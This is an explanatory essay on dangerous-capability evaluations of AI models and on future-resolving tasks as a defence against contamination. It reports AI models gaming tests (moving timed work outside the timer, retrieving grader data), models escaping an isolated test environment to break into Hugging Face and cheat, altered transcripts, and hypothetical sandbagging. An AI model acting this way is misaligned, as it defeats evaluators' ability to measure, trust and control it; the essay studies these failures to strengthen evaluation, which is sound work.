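# Future-resolving tasks as a defence for dangerous-capability evaluations

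## Dangerous-capability evaluations and how their scores mislead

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. AI companies run these tests on their most capable models, mostly before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. A model may score well without having the ability being tested, or score badly despite having it. One proposed defence against misleading scores is to use future-resolving tasks, whose correct answers nobody knows when the model responds. Examples include forecasting next month's events and predicting the result of an experiment that hasn't been run yet.

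Most of the tests concern biology and chemistry, where a model might help people make weapons; cybersecurity, where it might find and exploit software flaws; and AI research, where it might speed up the development of more capable models. An impressive skill in one of these fields is not necessarily dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a skill dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does not provide the centrifuges, so it can matter a good deal to a state with a nuclear industry and hardly at all to an individual working at home. The useful comparison is between what each of them could do with the model and what they could already do without it.

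Companies turn these concerns into thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April, sets out two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it speeds up progress dramatically, by which the company means roughly two years of progress in one.

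### How developers test, and what rests on the results

The simplest format is a set of questions with an answer key. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Agent tasks give the model tools and computing time to finish a longer piece of work, such as planning how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help and then rate how much it helped. Uplift trials compare what people achieve with and without the model.

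In one uplift trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons background 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders then checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. The twelve participants who had Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, against 6.6 for the ten who had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8. Even with a flawless protocol, producing the virus would have been hard, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts. CSIS reports that a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage task.

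Question sets are cheap and their scores are easy to compare across models, which helps explain their popularity. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Decisions about release and safeguards rest partly on these evaluations. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale after the model, working on its own, found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's maintainers) in major operating systems and web browsers, though the company's written policy did not require this. For models that it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time, and guards the model's weights against theft. Companies also have obligations, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga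 and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, traces to their own safety policies, voluntary commitments made to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) adds California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act to the rules that the company's compliance framework covers.

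### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A test can rule a capability in, by showing with high confidence that the model has it at a worrying level, or rule it out, by showing with equal confidence that the model lacks it. Few tests can do both. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate why with a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which undergraduates score 60%. Answering such questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very probably could not give that help. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that it could, and a reason to test further. Ho and Berg interpret the public biology tests in the same way, treating a low score as reassuring and a high one as "highly ambiguous".

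Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, appear to take the opposite view. They treat a success as proof that the model has the capability, but a failure as very weak evidence that it doesn't, because better prompting, tools or further training might have led to a success. Their best example is a cybersecurity test of exploiting a common type of memory flaw, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team then built better software around the same model, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when it could try repeatedly.

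Most of the disagreement goes away once we consider how close the test is to the harmful act. Breaking into a real system is direct evidence of a dangerous capability. Answering virology questions correctly is weaker evidence, and for such tests the cautious reading of a high score is right, since the score may not have come from the ability being tested. A low score on an easy test can rule out a dangerous capability only if the testers brought out the model's best performance (a process called elicitation) and the model was not holding back.

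Being unable to rule out a risk is enough to change a company's behaviour. Anthropic put its stricter "ASL-3" protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because, it said, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg quote this reason and largely endorse it. Anthropic did not announce that the model could help amateurs build weapons.

### Contamination, gaming and sandbagging

Contamination means that information about the answers reaches the model by some route other than the ability being tested. In the simplest case, the model's training data included the questions and their answers, so a high score reflects memory. To prevent this, evaluators usually keep the test material secret. Two of Anthropic's biological tests, for example, rely on data that Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has never published. In one of these tests, the model has to work out from a few measurements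 how a set of RNA sequences functions and then design better ones. Fifty-seven skilled people took the same test, so the model's results can be compared with theirs.

Gaming means reaching a high score without the ability the score is meant to measure. Mythos Preview did this in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in its AI research tests. In a task to speed up language model training, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timer, leaving almost no work in the timed part. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use for scoring and trained its forecasting model on them. The second case is also contamination, because the model got the answers during the test. Anthropic caught both by checking the transcripts and discarded the runs.

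Both failures inflate scores, and the immediate result is a false alarm. A developer may then withhold a useful model or add filters that hinder legitimate scientists. Inflated scores can also lead to too little caution later. Once everybody knows that models memorise tests, a developer who would prefer not to act can dismiss a true alarm as memorisation, which is very hard to disprove when the question set is public.

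An evaluation can produce an invalid score and still provide very good evidence of danger. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. The cheating invalidated the score, but the break-in was stronger evidence of a serious offensive capability than a high score on the intended tasks could have been.

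Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, by a model or by its developer. In a scenario Barnett and Thiergart describe, a model recognises that it is being tested for hacking skills and does poorly on purpose. The developer concludes that light security is enough, and the model later uses its full abilities against defences built for a weaker one. Developers also have a motive to sandbag, because a worrying result means delay and expense. Ho and Berg give this as a reason to trust outside testers more, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

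For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instance of sandbagging. It also reports that most of the biological tests used a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the training to refuse harmful requests removed, and that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic does not think this affects its conclusions, but it shows that scores can understate a model's capability even when the model is not deliberately underperforming.

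Underestimating a model's dangerous capabilities is a worse mistake than overestimating them. After an overestimate, the company can run more tests and relax its safeguards, having lost some time and annoyed some customers. But a company that wrongly clears a dangerous model may find out only when the model causes harm, and it cannot take back weights it has already published.

Each failure undermines only one of the two conclusions. Contamination and gaming undermine ruling a capability in, but not ruling it out. They may even strengthen the case for ruling it out, since a model that fails a test despite having seen the answers is probably weak. Sandbagging undermines only ruling out, because holding back can hide an ability but can't produce successes the model is incapable of. Fixing contamination would therefore make high scores better evidence that a model has a dangerous capability,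 without making low scores better evidence that it lacks one.

### Saturated tests and subjective judgments in 2026

Until recently, Anthropic organised its risk decisions around these two conclusions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy assigned safeguards by "AI Safety Level", and its system cards explained which tests could rule a threshold in or out. The third version of the policy, adopted in February 2026, keeps the thresholds but puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. The system card for Mythos Preview, the first under the new policy, therefore uses the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" less.

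The tests have also begun to saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them or show a limit to what they can do. Anthropic used to treat failure on a suite of automated research tasks as evidence that a model could not greatly accelerate AI research. One task rewards making a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up on it with forty hours of human work, and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. Anthropic now concludes that the suite no longer provides evidence that a model lacks this ability. More generally, it acknowledges that its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results".

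The replacements are indeed soft. Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. The company also tracks an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that its models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one divides the period. It attributes the speed-up to human research, largely based on interviews whose details it considers too sensitive to publish. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

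The September card shows the same trend. Anthropic did not run the automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because they no longer carry much weight in its decisions. The model's score on a test of running online influence campaigns fell in the range that Anthropic's policy associates with a higher tier of risk, but the company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated. For biology, it relied on experts, who can differ widely. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts. It also suggests that the RNA task understates the model's ability, because it estimates that the human participants had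 two to ten times the model's resources.

Mythos 5.2 came out in November, and the evaluation method had changed little. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the verdict on biology but asks what number would have reversed it. He rejects the verdict on automated AI research, citing an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

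Some tests with objective scores, such as the Dyno tasks, still separate one model from another. Much of the Dyno tasks' credibility comes from data that no model can have seen in training. But unpublished answers are still stored on someone's computer. An employee may leak them, they may end up in a training set, or a sufficiently capable model may retrieve them, as Mythos Preview did with the grader's data.

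Future-resolving tasks concern experiments that have not yet taken place or events that have not yet happened, so there is no answer key for a developer to train on, by accident or by design, or for a model to steal. Nor can a run of correct responses be explained by the model having memorised them. Keeping existing answers secret, by contrast, works only as long as everyone who holds them keeps them safe.

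## What makes a task resolve in the future

Whether a task is future-resolving depends on four dates: when the model's training ends, when someone records its response, when the correct answer first becomes available to anyone other than the model, and when the evaluators score the response. The answer may become available because an event happens or because somebody works it out. A future-resolving task needs the dates to fall in this order:

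$$t_{\text{training}} \le t_{\text{response}} < t_{\text{answer}} \le t_{\text{scoring}}$$

The middle inequality matters most. If the response comes before the answer, all the training that shaped the response does too, so the evaluators don't need to know exactly when training ended. Without this ordering, they have to rely on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its developer says it has no training data.

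The definition excludes the tested model from those who might have the answer because the model may be the first to solve an open problem. Such a task still counts as future-resolving, since nobody could have given the model the answer.

A question about a future event can easily resolve before a model forecasts it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 questions that the team's AI system wrote between 27 September and 2 October 2025, about events due to resolve between 15 October and the end of the year. AI agents searched the web for evidence between 21 and 27 October. Models then estimated probabilities from that evidence, and the team scored the forecasts in January 2026. A late-October forecast about a December event satisfies the definition.

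But a question can be future-resolving for one model and not for another. The team ran some models later, giving them the October evidence and a prompt with the October date. One was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released towards the end of the year, when some of the events had already happened. It got a Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better) of 0.134, against 0.149 for GPT-5. It was probably the better forecaster, but for events that had already happened, its score reflects forecasting only if its training data didn't include the news, and the order of the dates no longer guarantees that.

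### Five cases

Together AI's *Back to The Future* (2025) introduces a benchmark that asks AI agents about future events. One question was whether annual US inflation would reach 2.6% in June 2025. In early June, shops had not yet set many of the prices that would determine the answer. By 1 July the prices had all been set, but nobody had combined them into a figure. A few days later, only government statisticians had the figure. After publication anyone could look it up, although a model trained in the spring would not have it in its training data. An evaluator can still put the question to a new model today, telling it to answer as if it were early June 2025.

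| Case | Who has the answer when the model responds | What keeps the answer from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled event | Nobody | The answer does not exist yet |
| Undiscovered answer | Nobody, as far as anyone can tell | Nobody has worked it out |
| Secret answer | A few people | Their secrecy |
| Answer newer than the cutoff | The public | The cutoff, and limits on what the model can look up |
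| Backtest | The public | The cutoff, or only an instruction to ignore what came later |

Only unsettled events and undiscovered answers are future-resolving in the strict sense.

Events whose outcomes are not yet settled give the strongest guarantee against contamination. Together AI says that forecasting "makes contamination impossible by design". This is true of the outcome, but clues to it, such as other people's forecasts, may well exist.

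Evaluators who use undiscovered answers have to assume that nobody has found them, which they can't verify. *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (2026), a list of mathematical formulas for AI systems and people to prove, includes both undiscovered and secret answers. The organisers have secret proofs for some of the formulas. For others, they have only checked numerically, to high precision, that the formula seems to hold. The two groups look much alike to a model, but the organisers could leak proofs only for the first.

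Secrecy can fail even when everyone is careful. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own mathematical research. They had solved all ten, and posted the solutions in encrypted form on 5 February 2026 and in readable form on 13 February. They believed that the answers had never appeared on the internet or in talks, but one of them had put a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage, and a version of ChatGPT quoted it as if it were a full proof. On another question, the model produced a better solution than the human one, and the question's author then found the main idea in an existing paper. Nobody had leaked her solution, but most of an answer was already public without her knowing.

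*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next ten problems, for which the organisers took more precautions. Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only through a service that kept no data, and had to promise not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. The organisers first tried the candidate problems on several models and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published results. They then ran the tests themselves. Between them, four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Despite the precautions, three of the systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar problem, and several solutions copied his wording without citing him.

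Sometimes the model's developer is among the few people who have the answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a well-known set of unpublished mathematics problems, and, as Abouzaid and colleagues note, has access to some of the problems and solutions. Anyone reading OpenAI's scores therefore has to trust that the company didn't train on them, though access alone doesn't show that it did. Dyno's unpublished sequences at least belong to a company that doesn't develop the model.

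Answers newer than the cutoff are the easiest to collect. RealMath, for example, takes its questions from mathematics papers that appeared online after the tested models' training data ends. The weak point is the cutoff date, which developers publish to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date. It may cover only the main stage of training, while later stages add newer information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats only the release date as a firm limit, provided the developer doesn't change the model afterwards. Neither date is a safeguard if the model can search the web during the test.

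A backtest is a test on past events in which the evaluators treat the model as if it did not know the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) sorts such questions by the gap between two dates:

$$g = t_{\text{resolution}} - t_{\text{cutoff}}$$

Suppose the question is whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the question resolved before the cutoff, $g$ is negative and the model may remember the outcome. If it resolved afterwards, $g$ is positive and the paper classes the question as clean. This classification is good enough if the cutoff is accurate and the model cannot look anything up. But "clean" is a weaker description than "future-resolving", because the rule doesn't depend on when the model responded, and a clean question may have resolved before then.

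A backtest is useful because it gives results the same day. Paleka and colleagues describe asking about unresolved events and waiting for the outcomes as the gold standard, but point out that it can take months or years. But researchers have found many errors in backtests caused by leaked information about the outcome.

### Three awkward examples

Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. For most of that time anyone could read the code, and the model had very possibly seen it in training. The answer still counts as new because, as far as we know, nobody had realised that those lines contained an exploitable mistake. The task tests the ability to get from public material to the answer, so the relevant date is when someone first found the flaw rather than when a programmer introduced it. Similarly, an open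 problem in number theory remains open even if textbooks contain every fact needed for the proof.

A criminal group or an intelligence service might have discovered the flaw years ago and kept quiet. The task would then have had a secret answer, though a fairly safe one, because such groups have strong reasons not to publish the flaws they hold. A more likely problem is a public report that the evaluators missed. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its public dashboard of flaws found by its models that some of the real ones turn out to have been reported already. Evaluators therefore need to search for earlier reports after the test as well as before it.

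The second example is an event that people have decided on in private. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023, and the meeting was announced on 8 November. Suppose an evaluator had asked a model on 6 November whether they would meet that month. The officials arranging the meeting presumably knew of the plan already, so it could have leaked. The outcome was still unsettled, because either side could have called the meeting off. Inside information would therefore have given a forecaster a large advantage but not certainty.

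For court rulings, corporate decisions and official statistics, the safest choice is to date the answer from when someone could first have known it, which may be weeks before publication. The unpublished results of a finished experiment are also secret answers. A question about the developer's own decision, such as when to release a product, is a poor test of its model because the developer is an insider.

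The third example comes from Paleka and colleagues. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An evaluator who puts the question to a model in 2025 knows the answer is no, because she died in 2022. A model that has never heard of her death can work this out just from knowing the date and that it is taking a backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an answer already known in 2025 can't be yes.

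Future-resolving tasks can have the same flaw if evaluators are careless about which questions they score. Suppose they ask in 2027 whether an event will happen before 2040, and plan to score whatever has resolved by 2028. Unless something makes the event impossible, the question can resolve that early only if the event happens. A model with information about this plan does best by answering "almost certainly yes", because the answer isn't scored if the question remains open. For backtests, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which evaluators could confirm any of the possible answers by the time of the test. For future-resolving tasks, the same rule should apply to the scoring date, which evaluators should fix before the model responds.

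### Scoring when there is no answer key

Scoring is usually straightforward once an event has happened, although an expert who checked 100 of the automatically scored questions in the forecasting study found four mistakes. A model's answer to an unsolved question is much harder to score, because the evaluators may have no more reliable answer to compare it with.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *UQ*, which uses 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They began with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites. Simple rules removed about 99% of these, keeping questions that were at least two years old, had no answers at all and had enough views and votes. Language models then filtered out those that seemed vague, easy or impossible to answer objectively, and people chose the final 500. Most are about science and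 mathematics, but some are about history, puzzles or science fiction.

The team had no answer key, so they used language models to screen the responses. In their main procedure, a model first guesses the question from the answer alone and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and then judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The model repeats each check, and an answer has to pass all of them.

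To check how reliable this screening was, the team tried several versions on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, another difficult test but one with an answer key. When they simply asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each answer was right, only 13% of the answers it approved were correct. The strictest combination, which required two different models to agree, raised this to 40% but rejected three quarters of the correct answers. With weaker screening, models tended to overrate their own answers and those of models from the same company. Changing the screening method could move a model from first place to near the bottom of the ranking.

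For 144 of the 500 unsolved questions, at least one model's answer passed the screening. People then checked 91 of these and judged 10 correct. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist. The true success rate may be somewhat higher, because showing that an answer is wrong is easier than showing that it is right, so wrong answers tend to get checked first.

A screening score means little until people check the answers. According to UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, 88 answers from GPT-5 passed the screening, the most of any model listed, but people have confirmed none of them. o3 Pro has 75 passes and four confirmed answers. GPT-5's zero may mean only that nobody has checked its answers. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Today's models would surely solve more of the questions, which would leave people with more answers to check.

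Some of the 500 questions may already have answers. Nie and colleagues admit that some may be open only because they attracted too little attention. The questions about science fiction include requests to identify a book from a half-remembered plot, and anyone who has read the book may know the answer but never have visited the site. Such a question is not future-resolving by the definition above, because the answer is already available and the person asking just hasn't found it.

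The best undiscovered answers for an evaluation are hard to find but easy to check. A software flaw often qualifies, because the evaluators can run the attack and see whether it works. So does a mathematical proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. An ordinary written proof takes far more work to check. First Proof used 30 expert referees to grade 39 solutions to its second batch of problems, even though human solutions to those problems were already available.

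### Proving when a response was made

A future-resolving task is convincing only if outsiders can verify that the response came before the answer. Otherwise, a developer could edit a forecast after the event or publish only the successful ones. The simplest protection is to publish the response immediately or deposit it with someone independent. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the response may be a working attack on widely used software, and publishing it would cause the harm the test is supposed to help prevent.

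A hash commitment avoids this problem. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short code of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists two properties that approved functions should have. It should be practically impossible to construct a file that produces a given code, or to find two different files that produce the same code. Even a tiny change to the file changes the code completely. With the common function SHA-256, the code for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

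Suppose that on 1 March a model gives a 70% probability that some event will happen by the end of the month. The evaluator commits to the forecast as follows:

1. Write a file containing the question, the model's exact version, the forecast of 70% and a long random string.
2. Run SHA-256 on the file and post the resulting code in public on 1 March, somewhere that records the date independently.
3. Publish the file itself in April.

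Anyone can then run SHA-256 on the file and compare the result with the code from March. If the evaluator has changed 70% to 90%, the codes won't match.

The random string stops people from guessing the forecast early. Without it, a reader who knew the question and the layout of the file could calculate the code for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. *sealed predictions a solution*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a tool for sealing predictions, also combines a random value with the text of the claim before hashing.

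The relevant date is when the code became public, because someone can type any date into a file or table. Anthropic publishes hashes of flaws that its models have found, and cautions that the "date committed" in its list can be earlier than when it computed or listed the hash. An outsider can therefore rely only on the date the hash appeared.

A hash also doesn't show how many other hashes the forecaster has made. A dishonest forecaster could commit to ten different probabilities on 1 March and in April reveal only the best. To prevent this, the evaluator publishes the list of questions, the model version, the tools and prompts, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the scoring date before the test, and promises to report every result, so that a missing response is easy to notice.

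Registration can also restrain the people who set the problems. In First Proof's second batch, contributors had to describe in advance how new their argument was and how hard they thought the problem was, for instance by stating how long it had taken them. This makes it harder to dismiss a problem as easy after an AI system has solved it.

Even with both precautions, outsiders can't tell whether a human expert wrote the response or helped with it. Abouzaid and colleagues dealt with this in the second batch by running every system on their own cloud account, with a 24-hour limit and no human input after the start, and by publishing the logs.

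## Which kinds of contamination future resolution removes

The case for future-resolving tasks rests on a short argument:

1. If nobody has the answer when the model responds, the answer cannot be in the model's training data or anywhere the model can look.
2. The model's score therefore owes nothing to memory of the answer.
3. The score therefore shows the ability that the evaluators want to measure.

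If the answer to a question doesn't exist until after a model is trained, the model can't be remembering it. Evaluators who use undiscovered answers can only assume that nobody has found them. Even when the model isn't remembering the answer, a good score may not show the ability being tested, because there are other ways to do well on a question. How useful the defence is depends on which kinds of contamination the evaluators are worried about.

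### Five kinds of contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types: direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired. Each type gets past some precaution that would stop another, so an evaluator who takes a given precaution can work out which threats remain. The paper lists questions about unresolved matters as a remedy only for temporal contamination. The effect of future-resolving tasks on the other four types has to be inferred from the paper's definitions.

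Direct contamination means that the test questions and their answers are in the training data, for example because a developer's web crawl picked up a public test. A future-resolving task rules this out. People can discuss an election or an open problem for years before it is resolved, so the question may well be in the training data, but the answer can't be.

In derivative contamination, a secret test is based on material that is public. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private set of genetics questions written from published case reports. A model trained on the reports can recall their contents without doing any diagnosis. Future resolution mostly prevents this. For example, the articles used to write a question about next month's inflation don't contain the figure. It is less effective for unsolved mathematics problems, where an existing paper may come very close to the answer,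 as one did for a problem in First Proof's second batch.

Future-resolving tasks completely remove temporal contamination, in which the model's training data extends past the event it is supposed to predict. Suppose an evaluator asks which gene causes a disease, given only the evidence from before researchers identified it. If the model's training data included the discovery, the model can recall the gene, even if the question is new.

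Distributional contamination is harder to recognise because the question itself is new. The model can still answer it by following a pattern, because the training data included so many questions of the same form. For example, models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Future resolution does not remove this kind of contamination, since a question about next month's inflation, for instance, closely resembles the ones about previous months.

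The last type, acquired contamination, happens during the test. The model may find the answer in its working files, such as a version history containing the fix for the bug it has to repair. It may also find the answer on the web or break through a security barrier to get it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied web searches on six sets of medical questions. On one set, MedMCQA, the searches turned up answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The research agent they tested got 97.5% of the questions right when it had found only the answer page, compared with 87.3% on the whole set. On biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they estimate that such leaks inflated scores by up to 4%.

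A future-resolving task leaves no answer for the model to find, so evaluators can let it search the web. This is a considerable advantage for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a real attacker would have web access too. The usual alternative is to isolate the model and read the transcripts afterwards, but this may fail with very capable models. Angulo and colleagues point out that investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face found altered transcripts.

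Future resolution doesn't prevent attacks on the software that scores a forecast, because a model can attack it whether or not the event has happened. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI's first disclosure of the same incident indicated that the break-in had reached an answer key, whereas an independent investigation found that the models had targeted the scoring system. Angulo and colleagues treat attacks on scoring as gaming, not contamination, because the model learns nothing about the answer.

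Evaluators rarely report which of these types they have dealt with. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders review AI companies' system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluation reports. Of the 38 documents in the final sample, none addressed all five types, and only about 5% fully described protection against direct contamination.

### From an unseen answer to an ability

A model can beat chance on questions whose answers it cannot know, without much understanding of the subject. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tested small language models whose training data stopped at known dates. They gave each model only the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. They measured the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-growth quarter above a randomly chosen low-growth one, so guessing gives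 0.5. A model whose training data ended in 2011 scored 0.64 over 2000 to 2024, and still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which it could not have known about.

Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to associations with particular dates and eras. In a similar test, the models had to say whether the US Federal Reserve raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. The 2011 model scored 0.65 on 31 changes made after its training data ended, and the researchers don't know how. The samples are too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the results show that "better than chance" is too weak a standard, even when a model can't have memorised the answers. A fairer comparison is with a simple rule or a weak model answering the same questions.

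The best evidence on distributional contamination comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They worked mainly with Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, and searched that data for examples that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the questions in the harder CodeForces set. Developers filter out test questions before training, but no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these reworded versions.

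The team then split MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, in half and trained the model on reworded versions of one half. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other, which it hadn't seen in any form. When the reworded puzzles made up only about 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate at which the team had found such duplicates in real training data, accuracy on the unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points. The model didn't improve on a separate test of detective puzzles. It may have learned the style of MuSR rather than how to reason, or the detective puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement, since it scored close to chance on them throughout.

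The model's score rose even on the half of MuSR it had not seen. Scores on a series of future-resolving questions written to a fixed template could rise in the same way, especially if developers know the template.

Whether learning a general strategy from similar problems should count as contamination is debatable. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), whose *BeyondBench* consists of automatically generated puzzles, regard it as exactly the ability they want to measure. Angulo and colleagues think it depends on what the evaluators claim to be testing.

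For dangerous capabilities, I'd put the line where the test stops resembling the harmful act.

A model that finds a new memory flaw in software because it has seen thousands of similar ones is just as useful to a criminal as a model that finds it by reasoning from first principles. But a model may predict laboratory results well only because most published experiments of that kind succeed, and knowing this is little help to someone designing a new experiment.

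Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance on changes to a task that don't alter the ability it requires, such as different names or numbers, and reporting scores with and without them. Evaluators could do this for future events by asking about less familiar countries, quantities or thresholds, as long as they write all the versions before the model responds.

### How answers leak into backtests

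Backtests, which use events that have already happened, can fail in several ways, and researchers have now measured some of the damage.

The choice of questions can give away the answers, as with the question of whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of a dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and in at least 10% of a second dataset.

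Writing questions from news reports after the event causes a different problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, though they call this a subjective judgment. Simple classifiers could get over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts.

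Search is a bigger source of leaks. Evaluators often let a model search the web but restrict the results to pages from before a certain date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, fetching about 100 pages for each. Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave away the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

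There were four main causes:

- Websites update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new links. A 2016 article about North Korea had a sidebar mentioning a missile launch in December 2023.
- Dates are wrong. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- Omissions can be informative. A timeline of relations between the US and Iran up to 2025 didn't mention a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

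El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 of the questions. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With the pages that leaked the most, its score was 0.108. They had chosen questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller, but a leak of this size could easily make a poor forecaster look good.

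They recommend searching stored copies of the web instead, but didn't test this. Stored copies would exclude later updates and sidebars, but the search engine may still rank old pages using later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

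Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, compared leaks from search with leaks from memory. They broke each model's explanation of its forecast into separate claims, checked when each claim could first have been known, and weighted it by its influence on the forecast. For questions that resolved after all three models were trained, later information made up 0.2% to 0.6% of the reasoning without search and 16.7% to 18.5% with date-filtered search. Asking only about events after the training cutoff therefore gives little protection if the model can search the web after those events happen.

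This method detects only what a model writes down, so it probably misses some of what comes from memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only what was known before January 2023, and compared their forecasts of events before and after their knowledge cutoffs. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap, even though almost 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars get much more coverage.

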